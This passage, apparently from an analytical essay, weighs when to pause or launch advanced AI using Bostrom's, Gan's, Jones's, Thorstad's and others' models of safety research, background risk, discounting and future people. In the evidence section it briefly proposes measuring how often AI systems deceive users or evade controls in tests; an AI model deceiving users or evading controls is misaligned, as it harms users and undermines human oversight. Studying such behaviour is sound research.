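Gan's fitted productivity implies a 64% cut in hazard each year. With that rate and a p of 75%, Bostrom's model gives an optimal wait of about four years. But the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would catch up with a halted leader in about one year. On these numbers, foreign competition would end the pause long before the deaths of people waiting for AI outweighed the benefit of waiting longer.

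Rules that bind only the leader can raise global risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance of one. This is because the ceiling slows the leader late in development, which lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous.

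A pause by both countries avoids this, but each could gain by advancing in secret. In Gan's model, the agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could reach the frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. The time the lagging country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth.

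| Terms of the agreement | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. Those 60 months are about twice as long as this example would support, even with cheaper monitoring. The exact number of months means little, because Gan assumes what each country gains from cooperating. The finding that response time shrinks is more reliable, since it depends only on computing power growing while the frontier stays fixed. Response time would shrink more slowly under an agreement that also limited new computing power.

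Bostrom lists further ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, or exempt the military and push AI work there. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. He puts that lead at a few months at most, which limits how long the pause can last. He doesn't estimate how likely the failures are, so his list is a reason to design a pause carefully but doesn't show that pausing is worse on balance.

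### What evidence would narrow the range

Gan's results show how valuable better evidence would be. Showing that productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted figure would make both of the regulator's promises possible. Showing that it is at least the fitted figure would cut the cost to customers from 13% to 4.1%. Researchers cannot count extinctions, so they would have to measure something more common, such as how often AI systems deceive their users or evade controls in tests. They would then have to argue that the chance of catastrophe rises and falls with that measure.

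The most useful experiment would apply safety methods developed on one generation of AI models, unchanged, to a stronger generation and measure how much of the benefit remains. If half of what researchers learn stops working, learn-then-replay needs a productivity above the fitted figure. A lab could also test, on ordinary safety problems and within months, Gan's assumption that giving safety research 20 times its usual computing power makes it only 2.7 times as fast. Forecasters could help with little effort by estimating p both with and without a specified year of safety research, since Gan's calibration has only one such pair of numbers.

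Even after early success in lowering the risk, researchers would still know almost nothing about Jones's φ, the share of the risk that anyone can remove. Suppose p is 10% and the first billions spent on safety lower it quickly. Spending might be able to remove half of the risk at his central rate, or only a fifth at a faster rate, and the early results would look the same. The first case would justify spending 15.8% of GDP a year and the second 7.4%, counting the full ten years of costs, but researchers would find out which case they were in only when progress began to stall.

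## Background risk and what AI could protect against

During a pause in AI development, people would continue to die of ordinary causes, and wars, pandemics and other dangers would remain. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could even end humanity before anyone launched a safe system. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence that worked as intended could advise governments on the likely results of major decisions, help them avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. A longer pause would delay that protection.

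State risk builds up each year the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from making an advance, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Waiting adds state risk but lowers transition risk if people use the time to make the advance safer.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose that safety research lowers p at a rate of r a year, that background risk is m a year, and that a successful launch would end the background risk for good. If the only aim is for humanity to survive both dangers, its chance of doing so after a wait of t years is

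e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

where p₀ is p today. The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. As in Bostrom's timing model, waiting pays as long as the fall in p, r × p, exceeds the chance of missing a successful launch, m × (1 − p). The two are equal when

p = m/(m + r)

The table uses an r of 10% and a p that starts at 20%.

| Background risk a year | Launch once p reaches | Wait | Chance of surviving both dangers |
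|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | None | 80% |

The 2.5% in the last row is Bostrom's figure for individual mortality, and the 0.1% row uses a common figure for existential risk. Whether to wait 30 years or not at all therefore depends on whose deaths count as background risk. (Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months instead of none, because it also counts the time people live before the launch and treats the 10% as a yearly fall, which is slightly faster.) The difference is larger when safety research is slow. If p falls by 1% a year, a background risk of 0.1% justifies waiting 79 years, but the 2.5% figure still justifies no wait.

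Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites as a minimalist treatment of the same trade-off, leads to the same rule. The time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success has fallen to the rate of background risk, m. The chance of success, 1 − p, grows at a proportional rate of r × p/(1 − p), and setting that equal to m gives p = m/(m + r) again. Binder's model also lets r and m change over time. It implies that if background risk never falls below some minimum, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous AI remains, because it would otherwise certainly die out.

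Different decision-makers may have very different values of m. A government that puts its own yearly risk of destruction in a nuclear war at 1% would launch once p fell to 9%, although humanity might do better to wait until p fell to 1%. Binder points out that publishing a new safety technique could then backfire, by making AI safe enough for a frightened government to launch but not safe enough for everyone else. This would do harm only if something, such as an international agreement, would have stopped that government in the meantime. Otherwise, it would have launched at 9% a few years later even without the technique.

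The rule gives no value to life before the launch, or to anything AI does besides removing danger. It assumes that one decision-maker controls the date, that background risk stays constant, that safety research never slows down and that AI would remove all background risk. If AI would only lower that risk from m₀ to m₁, and the aim is to maximise the expected number of years that humanity survives, the launch level is Bostrom's (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), with risks to humanity in place of individual death rates. With the same r, an AI that removed half of a 0.1% background risk would be worth launching only when p fell to 0.5%, seven years later than an AI that removed all of it. If it removed none, protection would be no reason to launch at any p.

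### How large the other risks are

Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes contribute very little to background risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite an estimate, based on the record of past catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. That is about 0.01% a century, the same figure the philosopher Toby Ord gives in *The Precipice*.

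Nearly all the background risk therefore comes from human activity, where there is no long record to learn from. The 0.1% a year in the table, or about 10% a century, is a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, lists several well-known estimates that are higher: Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, a 2008 catastrophic-risk conference's median estimate of a 19% chance of human extinction, and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance that civilisation collapses this century.

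None of these three figures can serve as m. Rees's covers collapses from which people might recover, and the other two include AI, so using either would count the danger from AI twice. Ord attributes one chance in ten to AI, which leaves less than 7% for everything else, or about 0.07% a year. With that figure, the wait in the example is 34 years instead of 30.

Estimates for a single danger can differ far more than that. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the risk of biological catastrophe, with results ranging from 1.6 in a million to 2% a century, a 12,500-fold difference. If this were the only background risk, the wait would be 46 years under the highest estimate and 140 years under the lowest.

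The wait depends on the logarithm of m, so it changes much less than the estimate does. When r is 10%, a background risk ten times lower adds about 23 years to the wait. But safety research is unlikely to keep cutting p by 10% a year for 140 years, so at the low estimates, the right launch date depends mostly on when safety progress slows.

### Whether faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. Suppose that the world has to pass through a stage of development with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the risk is 9.5%. In symbols, the total hazard is

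∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly hazard at that level and s(A) is the speed at which society passes through it. Greater speed lowers the total, and stopping permanently at any level with a positive hazard makes catastrophe certain in the end. Even going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the last century again.

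Speed helps only if more advanced technology eventually brings safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this because richer societies will pay more to be safe. In their model, society chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, and at the best choice the yearly hazard multiplied by the value of the future is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future levels off and the hazard must fall as people get richer. With γ of 2, each doubling of consumption eventually halves the hazard. When γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly, or not at all, and catastrophe is eventually certain. A γ above 1 therefore makes growth protective, and it also makes Jones's planner reluctant to accept risk from AI for the sake of growth.

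In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, γ is 1.5, the hazard today is 0.1% a year, and humanity has a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs for illustration, so the 65% is not a forecast, but the gain would be small regardless because skipping ten years at about 0.1% a year removes only about one percentage point of risk. If the jump carried a one-off extinction risk of more than 1.1%, it would do more harm than good. For the same reason, a ten-year pause in AI adds about 1% in background risk, which a modest fall in p could outweigh.

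Transition risk may not fall with speed at all. Suppose that doubling the pace of progress multiplies the yearly transition risk by 2^ζ. Society spends half as long on each stretch of technology, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). Speed makes no difference when ζ is 1, which is what Jones's AI models assume. When ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the risk. A good policy response makes speed safer, because faster progress also justifies more safety effort. Once that effort has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

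ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

where β measures how strongly safety spending reduces the hazard. If β and γ are both 2, the limit is 3.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this model overstates the benefit because it assumes that safety effort protects against every experiment at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens does this, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) takes this as a case against slowing down in general. But according to a passage the newsletter quotes from the paper, faster growth raises transition risk when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, the safest growth rate could be positive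 but lower than today's. A pause in one technology is also very different from permanent stagnation.

The argument is weakest when progress is uneven. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology always makes the world more dangerous, while safety improves with time rather than with technology. Speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. The waiting rule describes a similar situation, since p falls with the time spent on safety research and an earlier launch leaves less time for it. A general argument for faster progress therefore gives little support to a race in AI.

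Their more optimistic results also require governments to choose safety policies well. One commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, no matter how rich they are. This is a serious problem for the model, because it has a single planner with no rivals, and the nuclear powers have not disarmed even though they are far richer than they were in 1950.

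Another commenter, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggested that stopping might be better if today's risk is low and a very high peak lies ahead. Suppose getting past the peak carries a total risk of 50%, while a world that stopped would face a risk of 0.1% a year. The stopped world would take almost 700 years to accumulate the same total risk. Stopping would then be much safer for the next several generations, even though it would eventually end in catastrophe.

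### Surviving AI in a world that stays dangerous

Removing the danger from AI gains humanity less time if background risk stays high forever. Thorstad's simplest model gives every century of human life the same value and the same risk of extinction. With a background risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect (1 − 0.2)/0.2, or four, more centuries. An additional one-off 10% risk from AI lowers that to 3.6 centuries, so eliminating it gains 0.4 of a century. If the background risk were 0.1% a century, humanity could expect 999 more centuries, and eliminating the same AI risk would gain about 100.

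Thorstad concludes that pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for reducing it. In his model, removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one extra century of life, whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century. Pessimism still weakens the case if later centuries are more valuable. If their value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 495 times as much as the present century when the risk is 2% per century, but only 4.5 times as much when it is 20%.

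Thorstad also shows how leaving out background risk can make a policy look more cost-effective. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would lower biological risk by 1% of its level in every century. At their highest estimate of that risk, the programme would save a year of life for about 12 cents. When Thorstad assumes a total existential risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250, more than the roughly $100 he gives for the best global health charities.

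The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", an idea that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, risk is high now because technology has grown faster than people's ability to manage it, but risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad agrees that such a fall could restore the value of safety work, as long as the dangerous period is short. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterwards.

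| Length of the dangerous period | Value, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts the reasons people have given for expecting such a fall in risk. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence or a deadly pathogen could probably reach them too. He also criticised Aschenbrenner's earlier growth model for treating consumption, not technology, as the source of danger. In the 2024 model, the hazard rises with technology, which addresses that criticism, but the model still relies on good policy.

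Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, which matters most for a decision about AI. Suppose that a safe AI would lower the lasting risk from 20% to 1% a century. Humanity's expected future would grow from four centuries to 99, and the risk cutoff for launching would be 1 − 4/99, or 96%. Safety work would also become more valuable, because each percentage point cut from p would be worth about one century, 25 times as much as if the background risk had stayed at 20%. Thorstad's argument is therefore a strong reason to neglect AI safety unless AI would make the world much safer.

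### Whether AI would lower the other risks or raise them

Bostrom expects different effects before and after superintelligence. AI systems just short of that level could spread the ability to make new bioweapons, enable huge swarms of autonomous drones, destabilise politics or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall.

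If such systems raised background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year, the best wait in the earlier example would shrink from 30 years to eight. Bostrom takes this kind of danger as a reason to keep any pause short once these systems exist. It is also a reason to pause before anyone has built them, which counts against his plan of reaching the capability quickly and pausing afterwards. An analyst can count a pandemic that someone causes with the help of AI towards p or towards m, but not both.

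A successfully launched superintelligence could plausibly protect against background risks, but this is far from certain. It could speed up vaccine design and help governments verify each other's promises. It could also help attackers, who may need to succeed only once. Rival countries might refuse to rely on a defensive system that one of them controlled. A single authority with enough power to prevent every catastrophe might avoid that problem, but it could abuse its power permanently, which might itself be an existential catastrophe.

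Some protection does not require superintelligence. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk?* recommends differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise say supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. If such measures cut background risk from 0.1% to 0.01% a year, they would also make it worth waiting 23 years longer for AI.

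How much risk AI's protection justifies depends on what would happen without AI. If humanity would otherwise face a 0.1% risk of extinction every year forever, it could expect to last 1,000 years. An AI that halved the annual risk would double the expected time to 2,000 years, which would justify up to a 50% chance of immediate extinction. If humanity would make itself safe by other means within 200 years, even perfect protection from AI would justify a risk of at most 18%. For someone who cares only about surviving the next century, the limit is 9.5%, which is the total background risk over that century.

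## Discounting and the time horizon

A 3% discount rate lowers Bostrom's 97% cutoff to about 44%, because most of the extra years come too late to count for much. The same rate can also be a reason to launch sooner. In one of Jones's models, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The effect of discounting depends on what AI brings and on why the analyst discounts.

### Reasons to discount

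In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), Ord separates pure impatience, which is giving a benefit less weight just because it comes later, from other reasons to discount. Most philosophers think pure impatience is unfair and set its rate at zero, while economists often use something like 1% a year. The difference is small over a few decades but enormous over longer periods. At 1%, damage that begins in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts for less than one year of the same damage today.

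Rising incomes are a reason to discount future money. If γ is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 4% a year. If AI raised growth to 10%, that value would fall by about 20% a year. This reason doesn't apply to years of life, since a year of life is not worth less to a richer person.

People also discount because they may not be there to enjoy a benefit. A 1% yearly chance of dying lowers the expected value of future welfare just as a 1% discount rate does.

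| Analysis | Pure impatience | Rising incomes | Chance of not being there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, on whether to use AI | 1% a year, after subtracting births | Through γ | A 1% death rate, added to the discount rate |
| Jones, on safety spending | About 1% a year | Through γ | Fewer years left to live when the risk arrives |
| Bostrom | 3% a year, with 1.5% and 5% as alternatives | Left out, but life after AI can be better | A separate 2.5% death rate |
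| Growiec and Prettner, on growth and extinction | 3% a year, not broken down by motive | Through γ | Separate risk of extinction from AI |

An analyst who borrows a discount rate from another study can easily count the same reason for discounting twice. Bostrom avoids this by using his 3% rate only for pure impatience. If that 3% had already included his 2.5% death rate, only 0.5% would be left for impatience, and the cutoff would be 81% instead of 44%.

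### How discounting shrinks a long life

Someone with a constant yearly chance of death m can expect to live another 1/m years. If they discount at rate d, those years are worth 1/(m + d) years lived today. Bostrom's death rates are 1/40 without superintelligence and 1/1,400 with it, so

cutoff = 1 − (1/1,400 + d)/(1/40 + d)

| Discount rate | Value of 40 years | Value of 1,400 years | Cutoff | Cutoff if AI also makes life twice as good |
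|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 33 | 175 | 81% | 90% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% | 66% |

At a 3% discount rate, a life of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as a life of 40 years. Even immortality would raise the cutoff only to 45%. Discounting reduces the value of better quality of life much less, because the improvement begins as soon as AI succeeds.

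With discounting, the cutoff also depends on when people would have died without AI. Bostrom's constant death rate puts many of those deaths in the next few years. If everyone instead lived exactly 40 more years, those years would be worth 23 years at a 3% discount rate rather than 18, and the cutoff would be 28% rather than 44%. The true figure is probably between the two, since most people now alive will die decades from now but some will die soon.

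### When impatience favours an early launch

A lower cutoff doesn't always mean a later launch. Suppose that p is 50% and safety research lowers it by 10% a year. Bostrom's formula gives these waits:

| Discount rate | Life after AI no better | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
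| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

When AI only lengthens life, its benefits come decades from now, in the years it adds to people's lives. Discounting makes those years less valuable, so people have less reason to hurry. When AI makes life better, the benefits begin right after launch, and people who discount the future heavily don't want to postpone them.

Someone so impatient that they care only about the coming year would compare a year of ordinary life if they wait with a 1 − p chance of a better year if they launch. They would never launch if the year after a successful launch were no better than an ordinary one, but if it were ten times as good, they would launch at any p below 90%.

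In Bostrom's model, discounting brings the launch forward if

(q₁/q₀ − 1) × r > m₀ − m₁

where q₁/q₀ is how many times better life becomes, r is the rate at which p falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after AI. If p falls by 10% a year, life has to become only 23% better for impatience to favour speed. If p falls by 1% a year, it has to become 3.4 times as good.

Bostrom also considers what would happen if people stopped dying before the launch. Impatience would then be the only reason to launch. With life after AI twice as good and p falling by 10% a year from 50%, the best wait would be 14 years at a 3% discount rate and 20 years at 1.5%. Someone who didn't discount would keep waiting as long as safety research made any progress.

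Faster economic growth also makes delay costly to an impatient planner. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model considers a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. In the cases he tried, the pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the yearly risk by a tenth instead of a twentieth. (Houlden later found an error in a separate calculation of the best length of pause, which had missed some worthwhile pauses.)

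All these models assume a constant discount rate, but people often discount the immediate future much more steeply than later periods. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who decides to go in and then balks at the cold water. A constant rate could explain this only if the swimmer discounted by about 50% a minute. Governments could similarly agree to a launch date for AI and then postpone it each time it arrived. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it if a single body controls the date.

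### Short time horizons

An analyst can choose a time horizon instead of discounting gradually, counting everything before it in full and ignoring everything after it. Under Gan's learn-then-replay policy, which puts safety research first, customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years but all of it over two, because they get no service for the first 30 months.

The choice of horizon can therefore reverse the decision. If a catastrophe would end all services, customers who look five years ahead should prefer the policy, but those who look only two years ahead should prefer full speed. Full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, but a quarter of the value is better than nothing.

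The important date for safety spending is when the danger arrives. Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 16.9% of GDP a year if AI's risk arrives in five years, 15.8% if it arrives in ten and 10.2% if it arrives in 20. If the danger arrives later, people have more years to pay for safety and fewer years of life left to lose. These shares are based on only one year of the cost. If the cost is counted in every year and p starts at 10% instead of 1%, the best shares for the same three dates are 28%, 16% and 6%, so the date matters more than Jones's figures suggest.

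The discount rate matters less in Jones's model. Under his original assumptions, with the risk ten years away, raising the rate from zero to 3% lowers optimal spending only from 16.9% to 13.6% of GDP. Jones estimates the value of remaining life from what people already pay for safety, so the rate applies only to the ten years before the risk arrives.

### Whether extinction risk justifies impatience

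Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that recognising a risk of extinction makes people less willing to prevent it. Having children cannot protect a family against extinction, so a higher risk raises the family's discount rate and makes it less willing to invest in anything whose benefits come later, including safety.

This reasoning is sound for a bridge or a pension, which would be useless after extinction, but it is a much weaker reason to neglect extinction itself. Suppose a planner discounts at 1% for reasons other than extinction risk and faces a yearly extinction risk of M. The future is then worth 1/(1% + M) years of today's welfare, and the next table shows how much a permanent cut in M would add.

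| Yearly risk of extinction | Removing all of it | Cutting it by a tenth | Cutting it by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 years | 0.8 years | 9 years |
| 1% | 50 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 5% | 83 years | 1.5 years | 0.3 years |

Removing the whole risk is always worth more when the risk is higher. The paradox appears only when most of the risk would remain, so that people saved from extinction one year would probably face it again soon. Thorstad's argument about background risk works in the same way. If AI poses a risk only at launch, the paradox doesn't arise, because the risk ends once a launch succeeds. Lowering p by one percentage point is then worth the same whether p starts at 5% or 50%.

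If an analyst adds extinction risk to the discount rate and then uses that rate to value a policy that would remove the risk, they are assuming that the policy fails. Growiec and Prettner accept this exception. If people believed that a pause or a line of safety research would work, they could support it and also lower their estimate of the risk.

The paradox could still correctly predict behaviour, but there is little evidence that it does. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discounted by about 33% a year on average, compared with about 5% in typical macroeconomic models. According to *Why wait?* (2026), mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than people and animals show. Adding a 1% extinction risk to a 33% discount rate would hardly change people's behaviour.

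Growiec and Prettner suggest that the paradox helps explain why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes. But they also say governments behave as if the risk of extinction were close to zero. A risk that people ignore can't make them impatient, so the paradox doesn't explain today's neglect. At most, it implies that publicising the danger without offering a credible way to reduce it could backfire.

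### Why a lower rate can justify more risk

Jones's discount rate for future welfare is

pure impatience − birth rate + death rate

Births lower the discount rate because they add people who will enjoy the future. Jones tests the effect of less discounting by lowering impatience minus births from 1% to −0.45%, which reduces the total discount rate from 2% to 0.55%.

With γ of 2 and a singularity that doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. Utility after the singularity is at its ceiling of 7, so V₁ is 7/0.0055, or 1,273. Without AI, ordinary growth eventually brings people close to the same ceiling, and V₀ is 1,234. A patient planner therefore has little reason to risk the whole future to get there sooner, and the cutoff approaches zero as the total rate does.

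If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in impatience raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Halving the death rate makes a constant stream of welfare a third more valuable when the total discount rate starts at 2%, but 11 times as valuable when it starts at 0.55%, because the total then falls to 0.05%. At that rate, V₁ is 7/0.0005, or 14,000, while V₀ is still 1,234.

Much of this increase comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After 500 years there would be about 12 times as many people as without AI, and the planner counts the welfare of all of them. It is a separate moral question whether those extra people should count.

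Jones argues that this growth isn't essential to his conclusion. He imagines a world where the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the cutoff is 50%. Longer lives therefore still justify a large risk, though one far below 91%.

A later version of Jones's model separates the rate at which people discount their own lives from the rate at which society discounts later generations. If people discount their own lives at 1% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of up to 25%. If the number of births is the same with and without AI, and we ignore gains in consumption, society's rate doesn't affect this cutoff, so a planner who cared much more about future generations would accept the same risk.

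Ord shows that the discount rate doesn't affect the highest extinction risk worth accepting if AI would multiply welfare by the same factor at every future date. If life becomes k times as good, that maximum is 1 − 1/k, so a doubling justifies a risk of up to 50% and a tenfold improvement justifies up to 90%. The result also holds for any pattern of population growth or later extinction risk that AI doesn't change. Ord warns that accepting such a risk would still be foolish if a slower approach could bring the same benefits more safely. The discount rate does affect how long a delay is worth accepting.

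The next table compares the cutoffs at Jones's two discount rates.

| What AI brings | Cutoff at 2% | Cutoff at 0.55% | AI's relative advantage in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity, γ = 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | Shrinks |
| Welfare twice as high at every date | 50% | 50% | Stays the same |
| 10% growth, γ = 1 | 36% | 60% | Grows |
| Singularity and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 30% | 91% | Grows |

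A lower discount rate lowers the cutoff for acceptable risk if the world without AI would gradually catch up, but raises it if the world with AI would keep pulling further ahead. A lower rate therefore doesn't always favour caution.

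## Whether future people count

If a catastrophe killed everyone in 2030, nobody would be born in 2090. A discount rate sets how much a person born in 2090 counts compared with a person today, but it doesn't settle whether that person's absence is a loss at all. A population axiology does, and in the formula its answer usually takes the form of one extra term:

value of a world = welfare of people now alive + W

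where W is the value of everyone born later. Extinction removes W along with the remaining years of the living.

### Four views, one example

Suppose that ten billion people are alive, all aged 30. Each will live 40 more years without AI, or 80 more with successful AI. Unless a catastrophe happens, another 30 billion people will be born, and each will live 70 years without AI, or 110 with it. Each year of life counts as one unit of welfare.

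The total view adds up all the years. A critical-level view counts an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a fixed level, here 50 years, so a life of 70 years adds 20. The average view uses welfare per person, and a person-affecting view leaves out the later people. In the table, the first number in each sum is what the living gain compared with an immediate catastrophe, and the second is W. The figures are in billions of years, except those for the average view, which are in years per person.

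| View | Without AI | With successful AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 400 + 2,100 | 800 + 3,300 | 39% |
| Critical-level | 400 + 600 | 800 + 1,800 | 62% |
| Average | 40 + 0 | 80 + 0 | 50% |
| Person-affecting | 400 + 0 | 800 + 0 | 50% |

Under the average view, later people make no difference here only because they live as long as the people before them. If AI let them live to 150, the average lifespan would rise to 140 and the cutoff to 64%. The critical-level view permits the most risk, even though it gives later people less weight than the total view. It subtracts 50 years from every later life, which makes AI's improvement proportionally larger. An increase from 70 years to 110 is a factor of only 1.6, but after the subtraction it becomes an increase from 20 to 60, a factor of three.

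The person-affecting view ignores later people even if humanity survives, because the existence of almost everyone in the distant future depends on what we choose today. Bostrom (2003) explains in *Astronomical Waste* that almost any important decision changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, and therefore who is born.

The choice of view affects the value of safety far more than it affects the cutoff. Lowering p by one percentage point is worth 41 billion years of life on the total view and eight billion on the person-affecting view. If there were 30 trillion later people instead of 30 billion, the total view's cutoff would fall only to 36%, but each percentage point reduction in p would be worth 33 trillion years.

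This relative stability depends on AI improving later lives as well as present ones. If later people would live for 70 years with or without AI, the total view's cutoff would fall from 14% with 30 billion later people to 0.02% with 30 trillion. A total utilitarian therefore needs to know whether AI would make the distant future better or only bring good things sooner.

### Ten million years of delay

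In a 2003 paper, Bostrom considers the second possibility. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about ten trillion stars, and supposes that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Counting digital people would make the number far larger. Bostrom concludes that this is a reason for caution, even though it seems to favor haste.

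Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while one percentage point of existential risk loses a hundredth in expectation. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of up to ten million years, and a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers p by at least a ten-millionth of a percentage point. In the earlier example, which considered people now alive and set p at 20%, a one-year delay had to lower p by at least half a percentage point.

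The argument assumes that later happy lives are good, that nobody discounts them, and that humanity has a realistic chance of lasting that long. In later work, Bostrom used a smaller future of a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10^16 lives, which is about 1.2 million times today's population. Thorstad points out that for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years, extinction risk must be as low as about two in a million per century. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity could expect only about ten more successive populations with 100-year lives. The total view can therefore put ten or a million populations into W, depending on the assumed extinction risk.

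### How little altruism it takes

Jones adds future people to his model of safety spending by multiplying their number by the value of each life. He counts one future population the size of today's and values each life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since a newborn has about twice as long to live. Including them raises the optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP a year to 29.5%.

He also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Counting the extra population raised average spending from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP and cut the share of simulations in which the best amount was zero from 33% to 15%. This modest moral change affected average spending almost as much as raising the upper limit of p from 2% to 10%, which increased the average risk fivefold and brought average spending to 20.7% without counting future people.

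These percentages count only one of the ten years of cost. If we count all ten, adding one future population lowers the p at which spending becomes worthwhile from 2.4% to about 0.6%, and if p is 1%, the best amount to spend is 5% of GDP a year. Jones's cautious estimate of p then justifies a large safety budget, but only if we give people not yet born this much weight.

### The case that leaves future people out

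Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to be concerned about future people to justify spending far more than they do. They start from Ord's estimates of a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Together, Ord's estimates imply at least a 17% chance of such a catastrophe this coming century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Each American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

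Their package of measures includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The itemised costs total $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They judge that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million and applying a discount rate gives the $646 billion benefit quoted earlier. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which is still more than the $400 billion cost.

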